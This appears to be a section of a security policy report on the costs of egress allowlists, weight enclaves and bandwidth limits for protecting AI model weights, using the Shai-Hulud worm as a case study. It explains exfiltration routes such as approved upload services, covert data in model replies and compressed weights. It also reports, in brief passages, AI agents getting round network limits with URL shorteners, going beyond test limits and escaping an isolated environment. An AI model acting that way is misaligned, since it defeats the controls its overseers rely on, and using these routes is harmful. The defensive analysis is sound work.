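**Building mirrors and gateways.** If all 150 engineers in Anthropic's security effort had spent three months on it, that would come to about 37 person-years, not counting the researchers who joined them. This is a very loose upper bound on the labor an allowlist needs, because default-deny egress was one of six results that Anthropic lists, and some of the engineers were working on reliability or privacy. A small team could probably build package mirrors and a request system in a few months if the company already had good records of what its machines connect to. Mirrors also need staff afterwards, because researchers will keep wanting new packages and models.

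Somebody has to review each request for a new destination and decide whether it is safe, whether a mirror could replace it, and how narrowly to permit it. Allowing a provider's whole domain takes less thought than allowing one storage account, but it would also allow uploads to a thief's account with that provider.

An allowlist can delay researchers who need a dataset, because a request that takes five minutes to approve can wait in a queue all afternoon. How much working time they lose depends on whether they have something else to do.

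**Broken tools.** Many programs assume that they can reach the internet. Some download a file the first time they run, and others check a licence or report usage to their maker. If the allowlist blocks the connection, the program may stop with an unhelpful error. At the start of a training run, this leaves chips idle. If 1,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each sit idle for three hours, the developer wastes $9,000, probably more than the engineer is paid for the time spent fixing the problem.

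Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, AI agents often look for other ways to finish and may go beyond the limits of the test. It therefore asks testers to check, before they start, that each challenge can be solved.

A frustrated employee may work around the rules by moving work to a personal laptop, or by asking for a much broader permission than they need so that they don't have to ask again. There seem to be no published figures on how often either happens at AI developers. A company could reduce the problem of overly broad permissions by making allowlist entries expire, as OpenAI does with permissions for sensitive resources.

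AI agents work around network rules too. Anthropic found Claude using URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A developer with many agents may have to test its rules against its own models as well as its staff.

### An illustrative estimate

This estimate assumes that a developer has 1,000 staff, that each makes two allowlist requests a month, and that each request takes 45 minutes of combined time for the requester and reviewers. The requests would take 1,500 hours a month, equal to about nine full-time jobs at 165 hours each, or about 0.9% of the staff's working time.

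The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Requests per month | Staff hours per month | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 1,500 | 9 |
| First months, with six requests per person | 6,000 | 4,500 | 27 |
| Settled list, with one request every two months at 20 minutes | 500 | 167 | 1 |
| Stricter review, at two hours per request | 2,000 | 4,000 | 24 |
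| Stricter review, but only for 100 people who work with weights | 200 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 staff | 10,000 | 7,500 | 45 |

The number of requests should fall as the list fills up and the mirrors cover more of what researchers use. A company that judges the policy by its first two months will therefore probably overestimate the long-term burden.

These totals leave out the delay. Suppose one request in five stops somebody's work, and that person loses four hours each time. In the starting case that adds 400 × 4 = 1,600 hours, which roughly doubles the total to 3,100 hours, or 19 jobs. If reviewers answered quickly enough to cut the loss to one hour, the total would be 1,900 hours. If approval took days and the loss rose to ten hours, the total would be 5,500 hours, or about 3.3% of all working time. Extra reviewers could easily save more time than they use by shortening the wait.

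AI agents could greatly increase the number of requests. Anthropic says its internal use of autonomous agents has outgrown traditional methods of controlling access. If each employee's agents generated ten requests a month, the developer would have 10,000 to review, which would take 7,500 hours at 45 minutes each. But AI can also help review requests. In 2024 OpenAI was using GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to staff, with people still involved in approving them. If automated checks settled nine in ten of the agents' requests, people would spend 750 hours on the remaining 1,000, half as many hours as in the starting case.

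A developer could replace most of these guesses with its own data. It could run the allowlist for a month in a trial mode, like the one Google offers for its perimeters, and count how many of the connections it would have blocked could be replaced by a mirror. Trial mode would not show how much time people lose by waiting, but briefly enforcing the allowlist for one research team could.

### The whole company, or only the machines with weights?

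The burden of an allowlist depends heavily on which machines it covers. A company-wide list affects everyone, including recruiters and lawyers who need to visit unfamiliar websites. A list for research clusters leaves employees' laptops with ordinary web access, and a list for the machines that hold model weights affects even fewer people.

| | Whole company | Research clusters | Only machines with weights |
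|---|---|---|---|
| People who make requests | Nearly everyone | Researchers and engineers | A small group |
| Ordinary web browsing | Restricted | Open on laptops | Open on laptops |
| Weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Code and research documents | Covered | Covered only on the clusters | Mostly not covered |

The narrower versions work only if the company also restricts what can be copied off the protected machines. If a researcher can copy weights to a laptop with open web access, a thief who controls the laptop can upload them from there.

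They also leave out secrets other than weights. An allowlist that covered only weights would not have applied to the documents Linwei Ding took from Google, and even a company-wide allowlist would have had to permit Google's own cloud.

Published security standards have concentrated on model weights. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels for AI developers. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, they range from SL1, which is enough against attackers with little skill or money, to SL5, which is meant to withstand expert state attackers.

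A non-profit task force has since started to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. The first draft, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, goes well beyond an allowlist. It has two layers:

- **The research network** has no connection to any outside network. Data from outside enters through a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for content designed to attack AI systems. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. Within this network, AI systems can run experiments with code that hasn't passed full human review, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments.
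- **Weight enclaves** inside that network contain the machines with direct access to the most sensitive models. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Large transfers out of an enclave have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The interactive coding ban would probably be hardest on people who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often try many small changes. The enclave rules could also prevent a developer from training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest the sites might exchange updates once a day on physical media, but call this speculative. The estimate above includes none of these effects and assumes that researchers can still get a connection by asking for one.

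The draft covers developing, training and internally using models. A developer can't serve customers over the internet from a network with no outside connections, so it would need to keep the weights of its commercial models elsewhere, probably behind a gateway and a strict allowlist.

For now, a default-deny rule on research clusters looks like the best compromise. It covers weights and much of the research code without making every employee ask permission to open a website. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted a version of it. A developer still needs tenant restrictions and monitoring for data on employees' laptops.

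### Does strict isolation slow research too much?

The best evidence that an allowlist can delay an AI developer's research is the workloads that OpenAI paused in 2026. The delay also affected safety research, since OpenAI says it is moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. In a 2024 post, OpenAI described research needs as varied and fast-changing, which makes it hard to write a complete allowlist in advance.

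Competition makes developers more reluctant to accept delay. A company that isolates its research when its rivals don't may fall behind without making the rivals' weights any safer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed or paused some work, but neither is stopping. Anthropic supports a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which would reduce this disadvantage.

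Other people think much stricter security is overdue. In a proposal published by the American think tank IFP, people who worked on the RAND report call for a national sprint towards SL5. They argue that AI systems are becoming part of the economy and national defence, while AI also makes less well-funded attackers more capable. Thiergart and colleagues add that a developer can't improvise secure buildings and specialised chips when the need becomes urgent. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

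That timetable may already be too slow. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI meets that date, the most valuable weights could exist before the buildings meant to protect them are finished.

Both sides have reasons to present the facts in a particular way. The supporters of SL5 helped to define it, while a developer under public scrutiny may want to emphasise how much it has given up for safety. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, which states that this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

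Much of the disagreement is about air gaps and enclaves, which would protect against states willing to spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The threat from extortion crews using rclone and a MEGA account is enough on its own to justify an ordinary allowlist on research clusters, which takes between 0.1% and 3.3% of staff time in most versions of the estimate. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a full air gap, so it isn't possible to say whether its extra protection would be worth the delay.

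## What could still leave through permitted destinations?

Many of the destinations an AI developer has to put on an allowlist accept uploads from anyone. The damage depends partly on the size of what a thief wants to steal. Over a low-bandwidth connection, a password leaves in less than a second, but a model's weights may take months.

### Approved services that accept anyone's files

- **Code hosts.** Anyone can open a GitHub account, and an account can hold files other than code.
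- **Model hubs.** Hugging Face accepts very large model files, so an upload of stolen weights could look like a researcher publishing a model.
- **Object storage.** A machine that can reach Amazon S3 can reach other customers' buckets too, unless an endpoint policy confines it to the developer's own.
- **AI providers' APIs.** Many accept documents along with questions. If a thief uses their own API key, the document goes to the thief's account. MITRE's catalogue already lists one campaign that used Claude for exfiltration.

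There seems to be little public evidence of large thefts through model hubs or AI providers' APIs. Theft through a code host is much better documented. In 2025, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) published its victims' credentials on GitHub.

### Shai-Hulud

The worm, called Shai-Hulud, spread through npm, the largest public registry of components for the JavaScript programming language. Accounts by Trend Micro, a security company, and CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) together give the course of the first wave, in September:

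1. A phishing email posing as an npm security alert tricked a developer into giving up a login.
2. The attackers used the developer's account to publish a malicious package.
3. When somebody installed the package, the malware searched their machine for credentials, including GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.
4. It sent the credentials to an address the attackers controlled.
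5. It also published them on GitHub, in a new public repository with "Shai-Hulud" in its name.
6. It looked for more packages to infect.

An allowlist would probably have blocked the fourth step, since few companies would have approved the attackers' address, but it would not have blocked the fifth at a company that let its developers upload to GitHub.

Estimates of the worm's size grew quickly. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, and CISA put the number above 500 a week later. A larger second wave later that year involved more than 700 packages and more than 19,000 GitHub repositories, according to ITPro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance*. ITPro compared this with 180 repositories in September, but that figure may be a mislabelled count of packages, since it is so close to the early count of 187.

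The number of stolen credentials is less certain. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025), a summary of research by the security company Wiz, gives about 400,000 secrets in about 30,000 repositories. It also mentions "noise" in the data, and many of the secrets may therefore not have been working credentials. But more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid in early December, which means many developers had been slow to replace them.

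In the second wave, the malware published the credentials in the victims' own GitHub repositories, where anyone could read them. A tenant restriction might not have stopped the upload, because it could have used an account that the company had approved. The attackers also didn't need a GitHub account of their own to receive the data. Charlie Eriksen, the researcher who discovered the second wave, told CyberScoop that several groups of attackers probably had the credentials already or soon would, although nobody had yet seen them used in further attacks.

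Internal mirrors would have worked better. With a read-only mirror of GitHub, a company can block uploads to the real site from its clusters. A package mirror can also delay new packages. The attackers published the second wave's packages over three days, and Eriksen found them on the third, so a one-week delay would probably have kept most of them out. But it would also hold up urgent security fixes unless somebody approved those separately.

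For laptops that do need GitHub, a company can give its developers work accounts that can't create public repositories. This would not stop a thief who uploads with a different account, so the company would need a tenant restriction as well.

All these rules depend on the software that enforces them, and that software can fail. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* reports that two OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that many of the company's most surprising security failures have involved sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls, even though the company has put more engineering effort into these than into other ways of limiting what its agents can do.

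### How long would a theft take?

A company can limit how much data leaves as well as where it goes. The time a theft takes is then

t = S / r

where S is the size of the stolen data and r is the rate at which the company lets data out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB. At 10 GB a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove it. At 750 GB a day, which is also Google's upload limit for one business user of Drive, the thief would need about 32 hours.

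The sizes in this table are illustrative. The documents row uses the number of pages Linwei Ding took and assumes 100 KB per page. The credentials row uses Xcitium's figure and assumes 100 bytes per credential.

| Data | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Time at 750 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 200 days | 64 hours |
| Weights, one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 100 days | 32 hours |
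| Source code of a large project | 1 GB | 2.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| 2,000 pages of documents | 200 MB | 29 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 400,000 credentials | 40 MB | 6 minutes | 5 seconds |

No practical limit on outbound traffic would do much to slow the theft of the data in the last three rows. To make the theft of 1 GB of source code take 100 days, the company would have to limit outbound traffic to 10 MB a day, which a few email attachments could use up.

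A slow theft helps the company only if somebody is looking for it. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that it misses a theft lasting t days is 0.95^t. That is about 93% for a theft that takes 32 hours and 0.6% for one that takes 100 days. If nobody is looking, the thief can take as long as the theft requires. Chimera was inside NXP's network for about two years, and at 10 GB a day a thief could take 7.3 TB in that time.

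A very slow theft may be worth less to the thief, because newer models may have overtaken the stolen one by the time the last piece arrives.

S is also less certain than it looks, because thieves could compress the weights before sending them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that this could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller, so a cautious company would base its limit on a much smaller file.

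### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for this kind of limit in February 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are small, but model weights are very large files. At the extreme, a developer might limit total uploads so tightly that an intruder with full control of its servers still couldn't get the weights out, while leaving enough capacity for customers to use the model.

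Anthropic announced a version of this in May 2025 as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic called the measure more experimental than its other new controls, many of which followed common practice elsewhere. It expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before somebody noticed.

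To build the controls, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. A developer might get this benefit even from a limit still too high to stop a theft.

Anthropic's bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. Its February risk report says they make stealing "multi-terabyte" model weights slower and easier to detect. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report lists bandwidth limits among ten security controls but redacts caveats on six of the ten without saying which. None of these accounts gives the permitted rate, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take or whether Anthropic has lowered the limits as it planned.

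ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who can get access to those systems. As rud.is reports, Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet withstand such attackers. A group like Chimera, if a state was behind it, could easily fall outside ASL-3's scope.

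In 2025 Anthropic described the bandwidth limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It later began a small trial of isolated networks with limited remote connections, but according to its *Previous goals*, it moved the first phase's deadline from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more general security improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

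By October, Anthropic seemed more optimistic. According to its roadmap, updated on 19 October, the company has built prototype environments, mostly to measure how much they would slow its work, and plans to move the systems that serve its models into isolated environments soon. The roadmap gives no figure for the slowdown, and Anthropic put little effort into physical security in the trial. Isolating the serving systems will not close every route, because they still have to send replies to customers.

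### Why serving customers complicates the limit

A developer that sells access to a model can't reduce its outbound traffic to 10 GB a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that large providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. Greenblatt's proposal assumes that normal traffic and the weights are similar in size. If a developer sends its customers 1 TB of replies a day, a limit that allows this traffic would also allow a 1 TB model to leave in about a day.

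A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out customers, who would soon complain, so the spare capacity matters more than the limit itself. Suppose customers use 800 GB a day and the developer sets the limit at 1,000 GB to allow for busy days. The thief can take 200 GB a day without disrupting anyone, so stealing a 1 TB model would take five days. If the developer splits both the traffic and the limit evenly among ten sites, a thief who controls only one site can take 20 GB a day and would need 50 days.

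The thief could also hide pieces of the weights inside normal replies to customers, which would require no spare capacity. In the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reader calculated that stealing a 0.64 TB model at 128 bytes per session would take about 550 months with 10 million sessions a month, but 5.5 months with a billion. A developer with more customers is therefore easier to steal from in this way, even if the amount hidden in each reply stays tiny.

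Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a language model's replies for hidden data. The model chooses words partly at random, but a computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted machine can therefore use the same model and seed to check whether the model would probably have produced each word. Small rounding differences between machines can change a word, so a thief can hide data only in word choices that those differences could explain.

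In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. That difference could determine whether the method is practical for a company that sends millions of replies a day.

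The largest model they tested was also far smaller than the trillion-parameter example. One of the five authors works at Anthropic, which has since built its own prototype to check whether replies to real customers come from a particular set of weights. In its roadmap, Anthropic says the purpose is to make sure that nobody has tampered with the replies, but doesn't say whether the prototype would also detect hidden data.

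Another approach is to send less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its network. Text generally compresses much better than model weights, so a developer could compress its replies and set a lower limit on outgoing data. The paper also suggests having a weaker model write the full replies, with the strongest model sending it only short answers to its questions. Customers might get worse replies than if the strongest model wrote them.

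Bandwidth limits also have to apply everywhere the weights are. Claude is available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. The 2025 ASL-3 document requires partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include audit logs and penetration tests but not bandwidth limits, though partners may have them anyway.

A developer also has to quickly copy each new model, a terabyte or more of data, to the sites that will serve it. If the developer exempts that route from the limit, a thief who gains access to it can move the weights just as fast. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing such transfers only between its own sites and only with someone's approval.

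### Which assets do these controls protect well?

The ratings in the table are rough judgements for a developer that has an allowlist on its research clusters, tenant restrictions on the services its staff use, and a volume limit on machines that hold weights.

| Asset | Protection | Main way out that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on research clusters | Strong | An administrator who can change the rules, or an exempt route |
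| Weights on servers for customers | Moderate | Replies to customers |
| Very large datasets | Strong if the volume limit covers them | Datasets copied to other machines |
| Source code | Moderate | Stolen credentials for the code host |
| Design documents | Moderate | Email, or any approved service without a tenant restriction |
| Credentials | Weak | Almost any permitted connection |

Model weights benefit most from these controls, because each control makes up for a weakness in the others. The allowlist leaves the thief few destinations, and tenant restrictions or endpoint policies block the thief's own account there. If the thief still finds a way through, the volume limit gives the company time to notice. Anthropic also has cloud rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which would help even when the transfer never crosses a company firewall.

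Protecting **code and documents** depends much more on the tenant restriction, since the volume limit hardly slows their theft. Staff also handle them on laptops, where a strict volume limit would interrupt video calls and ordinary file sharing. Neither control would stop an employee from photographing a screen.

**Credentials** can leave in a single short message, and a thief could then use them to steal much more data without using the company's network. Shai-Hulud used stolen GitHub tokens to list every repository a victim could reach, including private ones. Anyone holding such a token could download private code straight from GitHub, where the company's allowlist and volume limit have no effect.

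Making stolen credentials useless is therefore more practical than trying to stop every one from leaving. Anthropic requires employees with privileged cloud access to sign in again every hour, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved locations. Either measure would have greatly reduced the value of the credentials Shai-Hulud published. A company can apply both to its own cloud accounts fairly easily, but for outside services such as npm it depends on the controls the service offers.
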